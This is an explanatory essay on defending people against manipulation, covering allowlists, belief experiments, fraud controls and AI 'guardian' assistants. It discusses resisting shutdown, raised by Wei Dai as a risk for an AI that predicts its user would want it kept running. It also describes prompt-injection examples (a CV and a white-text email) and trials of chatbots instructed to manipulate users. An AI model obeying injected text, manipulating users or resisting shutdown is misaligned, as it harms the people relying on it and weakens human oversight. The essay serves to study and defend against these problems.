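If one in every 1,000 messages from strangers is manipulative, refusing them all is worthwhile only if the average manipulative message does more than 999 times as much harm as the average honest one does good. A ratio that high is easy to believe for unknown programs, since most people would gain nothing by running one. Most messages from strangers are worth little too, but a few matter a great deal, such as a warning about a dangerous medicine.

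Losing access to corrections is especially serious. Someone who believes a conspiracy theory and trusts only outlets that promote it will rarely come across a good rebuttal. The AI conversations that reduced such beliefs worked on people who had agreed to talk to a source they had no particular reason to trust.

Allowlists may also narrow over time. Cohen concluded that complete isolation was the only provably safe policy against viruses, but that it was unacceptable to anyone who wanted to benefit from other people's work. He found that less drastic policies also tend towards isolation, because tracing exactly where information has been takes too much computation. Practical systems therefore use approximations, and cautious ones block anything uncertain. Each mistaken block leaves users with less to share. A group of friends who drop every source that has once misled them could become isolated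 in the same way, and they would then see little that contradicted a falsehood one of them had already accepted.

Whoever keeps a widely used list gains power over everyone who relies on it. The World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* notes that certified authorities decide which signals of trust count as valid, and that C2PA's own harms analysis includes the enforced suppression of speech. For example, a government could require platforms to hide unsigned video and then make it hard for its critics to get certificates. C2PA's open membership rules reduce this danger but can't stop a government from passing such a law.

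Approved sources can also change. A newspaper may get a new owner, or a criminal may take over a friend's account, and readers will go on trusting the familiar name. Software publishers pose the same problem, but it is easier to fix because a company can withdraw its approval of a publisher and remove the programs. A reader who stops trusting a newspaper keeps many of the beliefs that came from it.

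The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano says people could avoid manipulation by talking only in controlled settings, but may not be willing to accept that restriction. He compares messages to bullets, and says that attackers usually can't force information in front of someone's eyes and that people already avoid many physical dangers without feeling that they live in a bubble. He worries more that people will keep arguing online and reject any protection that gets in the way.

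Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has debated the question with Christiano, imagines a world in which anyone can have an AI produce the most convincing arguments for a given conclusion and audience. Taking arguments at face value would then be unsafe, because any discussion could change a person's values in a direction someone else had chosen. Talking only to people one knows would offer limited protection, since a friend could use an AI to steer what looked like an ordinary conversation about morality over months or years.

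One reply to Wei Dai suggests that most people may already live in such a world. They dismiss clever arguments and ask whether the speaker seems to be on their side. This works as a crude allowlist, but it also rejects good arguments from outsiders. Experiments so far have measured only moderate shifts in opinion, but none has tested a friend who spends years persuading one person, so we can infer little from them about Wei Dai's most worrying case.

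### Whether a mind has a sandbox

Computer users can run a program without first deciding whether it is safe. They can put it in a *sandbox*, an enclosure where untrusted programs can run without affecting the rest of the system. In a simple version that Evans describes, the computer gives the program a copy of any file it tries to change, then destroys the copies when the program ends.

A mental sandbox would let people consider a claim without believing it until they had judged it true. Descartes thought that minds work this way, understanding a claim first and judging it afterwards. Spinoza thought that people accept an idea in the act of understanding it, and that rejecting it takes a further step. In the early 1990s, the psychologist Daniel Gilbert and colleagues tested which of them was right. If Spinoza was right, interrupting people should sometimes prevent the further step and leave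 them believing something false, but it shouldn't make them doubt something true.

In a 1990 experiment, participants read statements about the meanings of unfamiliar words, supposedly from the Hopi language. After each statement, they learned whether it was true or false. Sometimes a tone then sounded, and they had to press a button. Interruptions made people more likely to remember false statements as true, but not to remember true ones as false, as Spinoza's theory predicts.

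A 1993 experiment tested decisions as well as memory. Participants read crime reports in which true statements appeared in black and false ones in red. Some participants saw false statements that made the crime seem worse, and others saw ones that made it seem less serious. Some also had to watch for a particular digit in a stream of numbers while they read. These distracted readers recommended prison sentences almost twice as long when the false statements made the crime seem worse as when they made it seem less serious. The false statements had little effect on the sentences recommended by readers who weren't distracted.

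Later studies found that people can often reject a false claim at once. The Hopi statements were unusual because learning that one was false told people almost nothing, since a word that doesn't mean "star" could mean anything else. In 2005 Uri Hasson and colleagues used statements that were informative even when false, and interruptions no longer made people remember the false ones as true. Tobias Richter and colleagues showed in 2009 that people who knew something about a subject could reject false claims about it even while distracted. When Marion Vorms and colleagues repeated the Hopi experiment in 2022 with both plausible and implausible statements, interrupted participants tended to remember the implausible ones as false.

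Other evidence suggests the problem is in one way worse than Gilbert thought. In 2018 Myrto Pantazi and colleagues found that statements marked as false influenced people's memory and judgements about crimes even when they weren't distracted.

Spinoza's theory is therefore too strong as a general account of the mind, but people seem to have trouble rejecting plausible claims about subjects they know little about. A skilled deceiver will mostly use such claims. A chatbot that makes dozens of them in a few minutes may leave people too little time to reject each one, although Gilbert's experiments tested brief distractions, not long arguments.

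People also can't destroy the copies afterwards. Judges sometimes tell jurors to disregard evidence they have already heard. Nancy Steblay and colleagues combined the results of many experiments in 2006 and found that such evidence still influenced verdicts, though it may help if the judge explains why the jury should ignore it. Isolating the computer doesn't solve this problem, because a user can read something on an isolated machine and repeat it to people elsewhere. Cohen deliberately left this route out of his analysis.

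Courts use a more reliable method. They keep disputed evidence from the jury until the judge decides whether to admit it. This is default deny, and it works because the judge who examines the evidence doesn't decide the verdict. Someone reading alone has to both screen the material and weigh it, unless an AI or another person screens it for them.

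## Procedures that make whole kinds of deception fail

Some rules about logins, payments and voting make whole kinds of deception fail, even though the people they protect are as easy to fool as before. Computer engineers take a similar approach when they redesign a system so that a whole class of flaws cannot occur, instead of patching the flaws one by one. Courts do too when they keep disputed evidence from a jury instead of relying on jurors to forget it.

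### How engineers remove a class of flaws

Many websites keep their information in a database and send it commands in a language called SQL. Suppose an online shop finds a customer's orders by pasting whatever name the customer types into a command:

find orders where name = 'Smith'

An attacker adds a quotation mark and some SQL after the name, so that the command becomes:

find orders where name = 'Smith' or 'a' = 'a'

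The extra quotation mark ends the name early, and the database treats the rest as part of the command. Since "a" always equals "a", the attacker gets everyone's orders. Engineers call this *SQL injection*.

The shop can defend itself with a *parameterised query*. It first sends the command with a blank where the name will go, and the database works out what the command does. The shop sends the name only after that, so the database can only look for a person with that name, whatever the customer typed. This defeats every malicious input of this kind, including those that nobody has thought of yet. Deleting suspicious characters is a weaker remedy. Two American agencies, CISA and the FBI, warn in their alert *Malicious Cyber Actors Use SQL Injection Vulnerabilities to Compromise Systems* (2024) that it is brittle and that attackers can often get around it.

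The remedy works only where programmers use it. MySQL, a popular database, has offered it since 2004, but SQL injection was still on a 2023 list of the most dangerous software weaknesses and was the flaw behind the MOVEit break-ins. CISA and the FBI therefore want manufacturers to make the safe method the default and to check automatically for code that doesn't use it.

Memory-safe programming languages such as Rust remove a different class of flaws. In C and C++, a program can write past the end of a block of memory or keep using memory it has given up. Rust's compiler rejects code that might use memory after giving it up, and the finished program stops before writing past the end of a block.

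Google has been writing more and more of Android in Rust. Android had 223 memory-safety vulnerabilities in 2019 and 85 in 2022, according to the security company ThreatDown, and fewer than 50 by 2024, according to The Hacker News (2025). Their share of all Android vulnerabilities fell from 76% to 24% over six years, and *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that it is now below 20%. Google did this without rewriting all its old code. Its paper *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source* (2024) argues that using memory-safe languages for new code is enough to bring the total down quickly, because most flaws are in recent code.

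Vander Stoep estimates that Android's Rust code has 0.2 memory-safety vulnerabilities per million lines, compared with about 1,000 for its C and C++. The Rust figure is very imprecise because it comes from a single flaw in about 5 million lines, which Google caught before release. People have also had less time to find flaws in the newer code. But even if the true figure were 50 times higher, Rust would be 100 times safer by this measure. The flaw was in "unsafe" code, the roughly 4% of the Rust code where programmers can do things the compiler can't check.

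The safer language was also faster to work with. For changes written in Rust, reviewers spent about 25% less time, and engineers had to undo medium and large changes about a quarter as often. By contrast, safer procedures for people usually take more time.

### People as confusable deputies

A parameterised query works because a database can keep commands apart from data. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, says language models can't do this. If a company asks a model to judge job applications, an applicant can hide a sentence in a CV that tells the model to approve the application. The model predicts the next piece of text from all the text before it, so this weakness may never have a complete fix.

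David C therefore recommends treating a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy" and limiting the damage it can do when confused. One simple rule is that a model handling material from someone should have only the powers the company would give that person. For example, a model that reads emails from strangers shouldn't be able to do anything the company wouldn't let a stranger do.

This is good advice about employees too. A phone call can contain both information and orders, and the listener has no separate channel for orders that only the real boss can use. Under the same rule, an employee could do no more for an unverified caller than for a stranger, however familiar the voice.

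### Login keys that don't work on a fake site

Anyone who can imitate a login page can collect passwords, because people can hand them over. With a *passkey*, users have no password to hand over. When someone registers with a website, their phone or a small hardware key creates two linked numbers, a private one that stays on the device and a public one that the website keeps. At each login, the website sends a random challenge, the user unlocks the device with a fingerprint or a PIN, and the device signs the challenge with the private number. The website uses the public number to check the signature.

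Each passkey works only at the web address the user created it for, and the browser checks the address. A person may not notice that a convincing copy of a bank's website has one extra letter in its address, but the device will have no key for that address, so it will sign nothing.

Within one minute in July 2022, at least 76 employees of the internet company Cloudflare received text messages with a link to a copy of its login page. The attackers had registered the page's address less than 40 minutes earlier, too recently for Cloudflare's monitoring to detect it. The page immediately sent whatever people typed to the attackers, who could therefore have used a one-time code before it expired (Cloudflare, 2022).

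Three employees, about 4% of the known recipients, entered their passwords, so the company was not relying on unusually careful staff. The attackers tried the passwords on the real site but couldn't log in, because every employee also needed a hardware key. Attackers did get into Twilio, a communications company that suffered a very similar attack at around the same time.

Google's *New research* (2019) reports similar results from a larger, year-long study with two American universities. Codes sent by text message blocked 96% of bulk phishing attacks and 76% of targeted ones, while prompts on the user's phone blocked 99% and 90%. No user who relied only on security keys fell for targeted phishing. Google made the keys compulsory for its more than 85,000 staff in early 2017, and told KrebsOnSecurity (2018) that nobody had successfully phished their work accounts since. TechTarget reports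 that in an earlier two-year study, one-time codes failed 3% of the time on average and keys never failed.

These were not randomised trials, and users who choose security keys may be more careful than others. But Google required its employees to use them, and the way the keys work explains why they would protect even careless people. The effect is far larger than the 1.7 percentage points from phishing lessons at UC San Diego Health.

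*An Analysis of Attack Vectors Against FIDO2 Authentication* (Berladskyy and Aßmuth, 2026) found that attacks on passkeys themselves take a lot of effort, because the attacker has to get malware onto the victim's device or be physically close to it. Avoiding the passkey is much easier. A fake site can claim that passkeys aren't working and ask for a password instead, which succeeds if the real site still accepts passwords.

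Many organisations keep such alternatives because people lose their devices. In one of Google's experiments, 38% of users didn't have their phone with them when Google asked them to prove who they were. Singapore added passkeys to Singpass, its national login service, in July 2026 but still accepts codes sent by text message, so scammers can keep asking for them.

### Which controls would have stopped the Arup fraud

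Passkeys would not have helped Arup, because the thieves never needed to log in. In mid-January 2024, an employee in Arup's Hong Kong finance department received a message about a secret transaction, apparently from the chief financial officer in Britain. He was suspicious at first, but set his doubts aside after a video call with deepfakes of his colleagues. According to the South China Morning Post's *UK multinational Arup confirmed as victim of HK$200 million deepfake scam*, he then made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million ($25.6 million) to five bank accounts over a week.

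The employee discovered the fraud when he checked with head office (Prakash, *A deepfake ‘CFO’ tricked the British design firm*, 2024). By the time the police heard about it on 29 January (Hong Kong Free Press, 2024), all 15 transfers had gone through.

Calling back on a known number would very probably have stopped the fraud. Under this rule, an employee who receives a payment request ends the conversation and phones the person who supposedly made it, using a number from the company's directory, not the message. Like a passkey, the rule works even if the employee doesn't spot the fake. The call reaches the real chief financial officer unless the thieves have also taken over that line. Calling wouldn't have broken secrecy, since the chief financial officer supposedly already knew about the transaction.

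A call before the first transfer would have saved all the money, and a call right after it would have saved roughly $24 million if the transfers were of similar size. But a rule to call back would have to apply to every large payment. If it applied only when something seemed suspicious, it might well have failed, because the employee had stopped being suspicious by the time he paid.

A spending limit would have helped only if it applied to the total sent. The thieves got 15 transfers averaging about $1.7 million, and under a limit of $1 million per transfer they could have asked for 26 instead. If the Hong Kong office had needed head office approval to send more than $2 million a week, the thieves could have taken at most $2 million in the first week.

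A 24-hour delay alone would probably not have been enough, since the employee went on believing the story for about a week. It would have worked if the bank had also told head office about each pending payment, because someone who had not been deceived would then have had time to object. Requiring a second person to approve each transfer might also have worked, depending on how that person decided.

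### Whether the second check is independent

Suppose thieves can fool each approver 5% of the time. If the two approvers check a payment independently, the chance of fooling both is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%, just as it was for two computer designs with independent flaws. But if both approvers attend the same fake meeting, whatever convinces one will probably convince the other. The chance of fooling both could remain close to 5%, and the second approval would add almost no protection.

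Most offices are probably somewhere in between. Suppose that the second approver usually checks independently, but in one case out of five just takes the first approver's word. The chance of fooling both is then

0.8 × 0.25% + 0.2 × 5% = 1.2%

This is nearly five times the figure for independent approvers, and most of it comes from cases where the second approver doesn't really check. If training made both people half as easy to fool, the chance would fall to 0.55%. Making every check independent would reduce it to 0.25% without any training.

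Thieves can also supply the second voice themselves. *A fake CEO, then a fake lawyer* (Heaton, 2026) describes US charges against three people accused of using AI impersonation to take about $129 million from companies between 2024 and 2026. None of the three has been convicted on these charges, and lawyers for one deny them. In the alleged scheme, a fake chief executive phoned an employee about a confidential deal and said that the firm's lawyers would be in touch. A fake lawyer then called with the bank details. The employee would have heard two people agree, but the same caller had arranged both conversations.

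Senior people can be deceived too. An Italian bank lost nearly €100 million in a messaging scam in which its chairman believed he was talking to a lawyer, according to *Italy's top bank hit by an AI messaging scam* (Fadilpašić, 2026). Payment rules therefore have to bind even the most senior people, who usually have the power to waive them.

Hospitals have studied second checks more closely than finance departments have. Many require two nurses to check certain medicines before giving them to a patient. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* reviews observations by Westbrook and colleagues. Nurses carried out more than 90% of the required checks, but only about 1% of the checks were fully independent. In most of the others, the second nurse already knew what the first had found, and these checks did not significantly reduce errors.

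*Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety* suggests why. Nurses in children's units were short of time and often thought a second check unnecessary. One pointed out that a dose that was right on Wednesday was still right. A systematic review cited in *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* found too little evidence to say whether double checks prevent more errors than single checks, partly because most studies didn't establish whether the checks were independent.

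Nurses are guarding against honest mistakes, while a payment approver may face someone who is looking for a careless colleague. Finance departments can copy the procedure the nursing review recommends, in which the second nurse works from the original order and doesn't see the first nurse's result until afterwards. The second approver would start from the contract and the company's own records, and make a separate call.

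Two-person rules are less reliable when the people involved want to break them. Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch (2019), in *Do two bribe less than one?*, tested such a rule in a laboratory game where two people had to decide together whether to offer a bribe. The rule made no difference when they played once, but it reduced bribes when they played repeatedly.

### Delays that customers cannot waive

Since October 2025, Singapore's major banks have refused ordinary customers' transfers, or held them for 24 hours, if an account has at least S$50,000 and more than half of it would leave within a day. *Safety and Security*, a page from OCBC, one of these banks, says that customers can't opt out. This matters because scammers would otherwise tell their victims to opt out.

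The delay inconveniences honest customers. Fintech News Singapore reports that it applies even when people move money to their own accounts at another bank, since the banks can't check who owns those accounts. A patient scammer can also avoid the delay by having the victim send smaller amounts. A victim with S$100,000 could send S$40,000 on Monday and S$25,000 on Wednesday without reaching half of the balance on either day. The remaining S$35,000 would be too little for the rule to cover.

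Customers can also protect savings in advance with Money Lock, which stops anyone from moving the locked money online. According to the Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026), about 589,000 people had locked close to S$49 billion by the end of June 2026, or roughly S$83,000 each on average.

Scam losses in Singapore fell by 17.9% between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, and cases involving at least S$100,000 fell by 24.5%. These declines are consistent with the delays stopping large transfers. But Singapore also blocked more scam websites, limited the number of SIM cards a person can hold and introduced caning for scammers, so the figures can't show how much the delays contributed.

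Losses to phishing fell from S$30.0 million to S$9.6 million, but losses to business email compromise nearly tripled, from S$19.5 million to S$57.3 million. The police also say scammers continue to ask for cash, gold and luxury watches in person, which avoids bank transfers.

In 80.8% of the reported cases, the victims made the transfers themselves. Some keep trying to pay even after the police tell them they are dealing with a criminal. Until 2025, the police could not prevent these payments (Dawn, 2025). The police can now order banks to restrict a person's accounts while still allowing withdrawals for daily expenses.

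The police had issued only 18 of these orders by the end of June 2026, so they remain a last resort. They are also temporary. The Singapore Ministry of Home Affairs' *Restriction orders issued under Protection from Scams Act 2025* (2026) reports that by mid-February two of the first 12 had ended because they reached the legal maximum of five extensions. The police lifted another because they judged the person no longer at risk. An order protects the victim's money while it lasts, but somebody still has to change the victim's mind before the order expires.

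### Secret ballots and rules of evidence

The secret ballot also works because people can't waive it. When people voted in the open, a candidate could pay for a vote and watch the voter cast it. In a polling booth, the voter can take the money and vote for someone else. If a candidate would pay $40 for an extra vote but only one in ten bribed voters changes sides, each bribe is worth at most $4 to the candidate, so secrecy makes bribery a bad investment even if many voters would sell.

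If voters could choose to reveal their votes, buyers would pay only those who did. A phone camera in the booth, or a postal ballot filled in while the buyer watches, can therefore make vote buying work again. Secrecy also doesn't stop buyers from paying a rival's supporters to stay at home, because they can see who turns up.

American courts exclude whole kinds of evidence for a similar reason. Under the hearsay rule, witnesses generally can't repeat what somebody said outside court as proof that it was true. Lawyers can't question the absent speaker, so jurors would have little basis for judging the statement. The rule resembles Cohen's limit on how many times information can pass from one user to another. The hearsay rule also keeps out many true statements, so courts have had to make a long list of exceptions.

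### Decisions without a gate

Logins, payments, ballots and verdicts all have to pass through a point where a rule can stop them before they take effect, but beliefs don't. Since people often don't notice their beliefs changing, Ginis and Klein suggest that people track their beliefs over time. Such a record might show someone that their opinion of a political party had shifted since they began discussing it with a chatbot, but they would still have to decide whether the chatbot had misled them or taught them something.

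One reply is that protecting decisions matters most. False beliefs do much of their harm when people act on them, and the biggest decisions in companies and governments already need somebody's signature. Better procedures, unlike an allowlist, would also leave people free to read and discuss whatever they liked.

This argument is strong when an organisation can say in advance what a proper decision looks like, as Arup could for a large payment. It is weaker when the attacker has already changed what the decision-makers want. Suppose all the directors of a company spend a year getting advice from the same biased AI assistant and come to believe a bad supplier is excellent. Even if each director confirms that the request is genuine and approves the contract separately, they will all make the same mistake, because their approvals are no more independent than those of two people in the same fake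 meeting.

Elections have the same weakness. A secret ballot protects a voter from bribes and threats, but it still records a choice that came from months of manipulation. Many other important decisions, such as whether to take a medicine or stop speaking to a relative, need nobody else's approval, and few people would want to change that.

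## AI assistants as guardians of belief

Someone deciding alone whether to take a medicine has no second approver, but an AI could partly fill that role. A *guardian assistant* is an AI that reads messages before or alongside a person and warns, filters or explains. It doesn't get tired, and it may notice tricks that the person misses. But its mistakes can harm anyone who relies on it, so it needs at least as much scrutiny as the messages it reads.

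### Three demands on a gatekeeper

The *trusted computing base* of a computer system is the set of parts whose failure would defeat its security, however well the other parts work. These parts are called "trusted" because security depends on them, whether or not they are trustworthy. Engineers try to keep the base small because a single flaw in it can compromise the whole system.

Much of the thinking behind this comes from *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), written for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Any of them might write a program to read files they weren't cleared to see. Anderson proposed a "reference monitor", which checks every attempt by a program to use data or another program against a list of what its user may do.

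Anderson set three requirements for the checking component. It must run every time, because any program that can skip the check has to be as trustworthy as the checker. It must be tamper-proof. It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, since otherwise nobody can know it works in every case.

One commercial system of the time, the HIS 635 computer with the GCOS III operating system, failed on all three counts. Its hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory. But to read a file, the program had to call the operating system, which mostly ran with that check switched off. Any checking was then left to the operating system itself, which had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely. Testers had also broken into it several times.

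A guardian assistant that runs in a web browser misses phone calls, television and conversations over dinner. By Anderson's reasoning, every channel it misses becomes part of the trusted base, so a friend at dinner has to be as reliable as the guardian. A device that listened to everything its owner heard would cover most of these channels, but few owners or their friends would accept it.

A guardian is easy to tamper with because it has to read what the attacker writes. For example, a scammer could hide a sentence in an email, in white text on a white background, telling any AI that reads it to report the message as safe. An attacker can also try to persuade the owner to turn the guardian off, which the owner can usually do.

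One guardian that researchers tested in 2026 used a model with 70 billion parameters, more than 200,000 times the number of instructions in GCOS III. Parameters and instructions aren't strictly comparable, but nobody can analyse either system completely.

Anderson assumed that an outside authority would draw up a list for his monitor to compare each request with. A guardian has no such list, because nobody can draw one up for beliefs.

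Guardians can still be useful, just as email filters are well worth having even though they let some spam through. Anderson's demands matter most when an attacker will keep looking for a gap and needs to find only one.

### Why an obedient AI depends on its user's judgement

In 2019 Paul Christiano asked whether people with aligned AI systems, which try to do what people want, could compete with an unaligned AI, which has goals of its own. Suppose an unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and people control the other 99%. Jessica Taylor had argued that people could divide into 99 groups, each as good at gaining influence as the unaligned AI. By symmetry, each group should end up with as much influence as the AI, leaving people with 99% of the total.

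This depends on Christiano's *strategy-stealing assumption*. It holds that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources has an equivalent strategy that would gain about as much influence. The influence must be flexible, because people don't yet know what they want in the long run. The name comes from game theory, where it is enough that one player could have used the other's strategy, without actually copying it.

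Christiano listed eleven ways the assumption might fail, and two of them involve persuasion. One, which he calls "persuasion as fragility", arises because an aligned AI does whatever a certain person wants. An attacker doesn't have to break into the AI or kill the person if it can change what the person wants. This attack doesn't work on an AI with a fixed goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, because its goal doesn't depend on what anyone wants. The aligned AI's trusted computing base therefore includes the user's judgement, which strangers can try to influence by talking to the user.

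"Asymmetric persuasion" means that some values are easier to spread than others. In Christiano's example, people might more easily accept a simple ideology, such as making the universe as complex as possible, than a subtler set of values. Supporters of the simple ideology could then gain influence through persuasion, and their opponents would have no equivalent strategy.

Equal resources don't help much in that case. Suppose two movements each start with half the population and spend the same amount on persuasion. Each year the movement with the simple message wins over 4% of the other side, while the one with the subtle message wins over 2%. The simple movement will grow until it has two-thirds of the population, when its gains and losses balance.

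Christiano considers this more important than fragility, because it could matter before anyone builds a very powerful AI. He still thinks the strategy-stealing assumption is close enough to the truth to be a useful starting point, partly because a majority can stop a minority from doing something harmful. Some readers found his list of exceptions more convincing than his conclusion.

An AI could avoid some of the fragility by acting on what its user would want after careful reflection, which is closer to what Christiano usually means by a person's preferences. Misleading the user would then do less damage, but the AI's prediction of what the user would want on reflection would become part of the trusted base. Wei Dai pointed out that such an AI might resist being switched off if it predicted, rightly or wrongly, that its user would on reflection want it to keep running. Christiano replied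 that it may be safer to make the AI always accept correction. That puts the user's present judgement back in the trusted base, so it again needs protection.

### Christiano's case for a guardian

Christiano expects automated systems to read most messages before he does and tell him what effect each is meant to have. In an online exchange with Wei Dai, he argued that this could work even against a very capable manipulator.

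Christiano thinks that recognising a manipulative message takes about as much sophistication as producing it, because an attacker's AI that chooses a message to lead him into a mistake must be able to predict that it will. This is clearest when the attacker generates many messages and picks the one most likely to work, since an equally capable guardian would make the same prediction about that message and could warn him. If the message contained a false claim, the guardian would explain the error, and if it contained a threat, the guardian would help him follow whatever policy he had chosen for dealing with threats.

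The guardian doesn't have to catch every attack, because Christiano also expects most people who want his attention to put down a deposit or accept legal liability. Suppose a stranger has to deposit $10 with each message and loses it if a guardian catches the message being manipulative. Even if guardians catch only one manipulative message in five, a manipulative message costs its sender $2 on average. That is 25,000 times what spammers paid in 2008, which was $80 per million messages. Honest senders lose nothing unless a guardian wrongly accuses them.

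An equally capable AI could also protect its own decisions from a message that had already persuaded its user. Suppose the AI knows that a certain speech raises the user's support for a law by 10 points, whatever the law's merits. If the speech raises the user's support from 50 to 60, the AI can still act as if it were 50, but the user keeps the new opinion.

The argument is strongest for false statements and threats, where the guardian can point to something specific. Wei Dai was thinking of the friend whose AI spends years steering an ordinary-looking conversation about morality. He asked what a guardian could usefully say about any single message in it.

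### What the defender doesn't see

The defender's task is difficult partly because the attacker sees several possible messages, while the defender sees only the one that arrives. Christiano accepted that a guardian might be able to tell which of two messages pushed harder towards a conclusion, but not whether the push was suspicious. A message may be persuasive because somebody selected it, or because its conclusion is right. He replied that repeated selection would eventually become noticeable.

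A worked example suggests how soon. Suppose an attacker's AI writes four messages that a sincere person might naturally have sent, and always sends the most persuasive. If we rank natural messages by how strongly they push the reader towards the attacker's conclusion, an honest sender's messages will average the 50th percentile. The best of four will average

4/(4+1) = 80th percentile

A single message at the 80th percentile of persuasiveness is weak evidence of an attack, since a fifth of honest people's messages are at least that persuasive. But over 20 independent messages, an honest sender's average percentile will usually be within about 6 points of 50. If the guardian raises an alarm whenever the average exceeds 70, it will catch nearly all attackers whose messages are typically around the 80th percentile, and it will falsely accuse about one honest sender in 1,000. If only one sender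 in 1,000 is an attacker, about half of its alarms will be correct.

An attacker who selects messages less often can send more selected messages before being caught. If the AI picks the best of four only once in every five messages, the average falls to the 56th percentile. The excess over an honest sender is a fifth as large, so the guardian needs about 25 times as many messages, or 500, to detect the selection with the same confidence. By then the attacker has sent 100 selected messages instead of 20. This is a problem for defending against manipulation that lasts for years.

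All of this requires an accurate estimate of what the natural messages would have been. An unusually eloquent person, or someone with a strong case, may also average the 80th percentile. If the guardian compares senders with their own past messages instead, an attacker who has used AI from the start will look normal. The comparison also becomes less useful if most honest people let an AI choose their best draft.

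Wei Dai's second objection was that the guardian may not recognise the error. The attack might rest on a false philosophical claim, and nobody knows which kinds of reasoning reliably lead to true conclusions in philosophy. A guardian as skilled as the attacker could predict that its owner would accept the claim without knowing whether accepting it would be a mistake. Christiano's main answer was to put off the hardest moral questions until after the most dangerous period of AI development. In the meantime, people could tell their AI systems not to treat arguments from untrusted sources as evidence about what is good.

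Wei Dai also feared that guardians would come to steer moral debate. One way to detect manipulation is to predict what a person would normally say and flag anything surprising. If Wei Dai honestly changed sides on a moral question and wanted to tell Christiano, Wei Dai's own AI might warn that doing so would make Christiano's AI suspicious and could lead it to block future messages. People would then learn to say what the guardians expected. Correcting the guardians might even be impossible, because anyone who proposed a change could look like an attacker.

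Christiano would rather have a guardian judge the effects of a message than guess whether its sender had been manipulated. That avoids punishing people merely for changing their minds. But he conceded that against an attack of natural-looking messages, his method would look a lot like the one Wei Dai described, because both need an idea of what people would have said otherwise.

His argument therefore supports using an AI guardian against lies, threats and crude pressure much better than it supports using one against a slow campaign to change someone's values. It also depends on the defender's AI being as capable as the attacker's, which may not be true for someone using a cheap or outdated assistant.

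### Trials with people

Researchers have so far tested guardians against much simpler attacks. In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) asked 150 Americans to use a chatbot to plan a trip to Paris and research a work presentation. In 10 of its 28 replies, the chatbot had instructions to use a trick, such as flattering the user, favouring one brand or claiming to have human memories. A separate model read the conversation, and for some participants an animated dog barked when the model detected a trick. The alert named the suspected kind of trick and prompted the user to think again.

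People without a guardian followed 71.7% of the manipulative recommendations, while people who got warnings they could dismiss followed 53.7%. Half of the people without a guardian chose a hotel that cost more and had worse ratings than the alternative, compared with 13% of those who got these warnings. A third group had to write a reply to each warning before continuing. They followed 63.0% of the recommendations, which was not significantly different from the rate without a guardian. Having to reply may have annoyed people without making them think harder, though the comparison is rough because each group had only 30 people.

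The warnings changed what people did without making them noticeably better at recognising manipulation. Participants could flag any message they thought was manipulative, but 80% of them flagged none of the scripted tricks. Flattery was especially effective. People flagged it only 4% of the time and followed 77% of the recommendations that came with it.

This guardian also raised many false alarms. For the people who could dismiss its warnings, it missed an average of 1.3 of the 10 scripted tricks and gave about four warnings about the other 18 replies, which weren't supposed to contain any. Human coders found few real tricks in such replies, so about a third of the guardian's warnings were wrong. That share would be much higher in ordinary use. If one reply in 100 were manipulative and the error rates stayed the same, about 96% of the warnings would be wrong, and people would probably start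 ignoring them.

A larger experiment shows how much a nearly perfect detector might achieve. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) had 488 people ask a chatbot for advice on subjects such as managing money, while the chatbot secretly pushed them towards a harmful belief. About half used an interface that displayed a warning after the third reply that the chatbot could be manipulative. It then labelled each manipulative reply, and users could click to see which words were manipulative and what hidden aim they might serve. On a 100-point scale, people with this help moved 3.3 points towards the harmful belief, compared with 15.3 points for those without it.

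But the interface identified each trick by reading the plan the chatbot made before writing its reply, so it didn't have to detect anything. Smith and colleagues had also tried using a language model to identify the tricks from the text alone. The model's labels scored between 0.01 and 0.11 for agreement with those of two human judges, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The judges didn't agree closely with each other either, scoring 0.35 to 0.49.

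Poonsiriwong and colleagues' model did much better, probably because its task was easier. Their chatbot's tricks were blatant enough for two human judges to agree at 0.78 on whether one was present, whereas Smith and colleagues had deliberately made their chatbot subtle. Smith and colleagues' result is a problem for Christiano's claim that recognising manipulation takes about as much skill as producing it, because language models can already manipulate people subtly, yet the model in that test could barely identify the tricks. The test demanded more than his claim requires, since a guardian could predict that a reply would mislead someone without naming the trick. But if a guardian could warn only that a reply may mislead, its owner would have little to check.

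Phone scams follow a more predictable course. *SCRIPTMIND* (2026) tested warnings during simulated calls that might be genuine or fraudulent. One group got no warning, and another got a single warning when the caller began asking for financial information. For a third group, an AI predicted at each stage of the scam what the caller would say next. These predictions made people more suspicious, while the single warning did no better than none. A prediction may be more convincing than a general warning because the listener can hear it come true. However, the participants knew beforehand that some calls might be scams, so they were already more suspicious than most people answering the phone.

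### What a guardian does to its owner

People who used Smith and colleagues' interface trusted the chatbot much less. They rated its good intentions at 3.5 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.0 for people without the interface. Their willingness to follow its advice also fell, but by less, which suggests that knowing an adviser is biased doesn't always stop people from taking its advice.

They also kept talking. About 40% of their messages contained no resistance, and fewer than 5% challenged the chatbot's motives. Smith and colleagues worry about a "protective honeypot", in which a guardian makes people feel safe enough to continue a conversation they should leave, much as drivers might go faster because they are wearing a seat belt.

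Every participant in that experiment talked to a manipulative chatbot, so the results can't show how the same warnings would affect someone with an honest adviser. After participants learned what the chatbot had been doing, their trust in AI assistants in general fell, whether or not they had seen the warnings. The belief that assistants have their users' interests at heart fell further among those who had seen them. If warnings about one bad chatbot make people distrust good ones, a guardian could lead them to ignore useful advice.

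### How guardians fail

An injected instruction, like the white text in the scam email, does the most harm when the guardian can act on its owner's behalf. If the guardian can only show warnings, a successful attack leaves the owner roughly where they would have been without a guardian, or a little worse off if relying on it had made them less careful. If it can also delete messages or make payments, the attacker may gain those powers too. As with other programs that can be tricked into misusing their authority, known as confused deputies, the safest course is to let the guardian do very little apart from warn.

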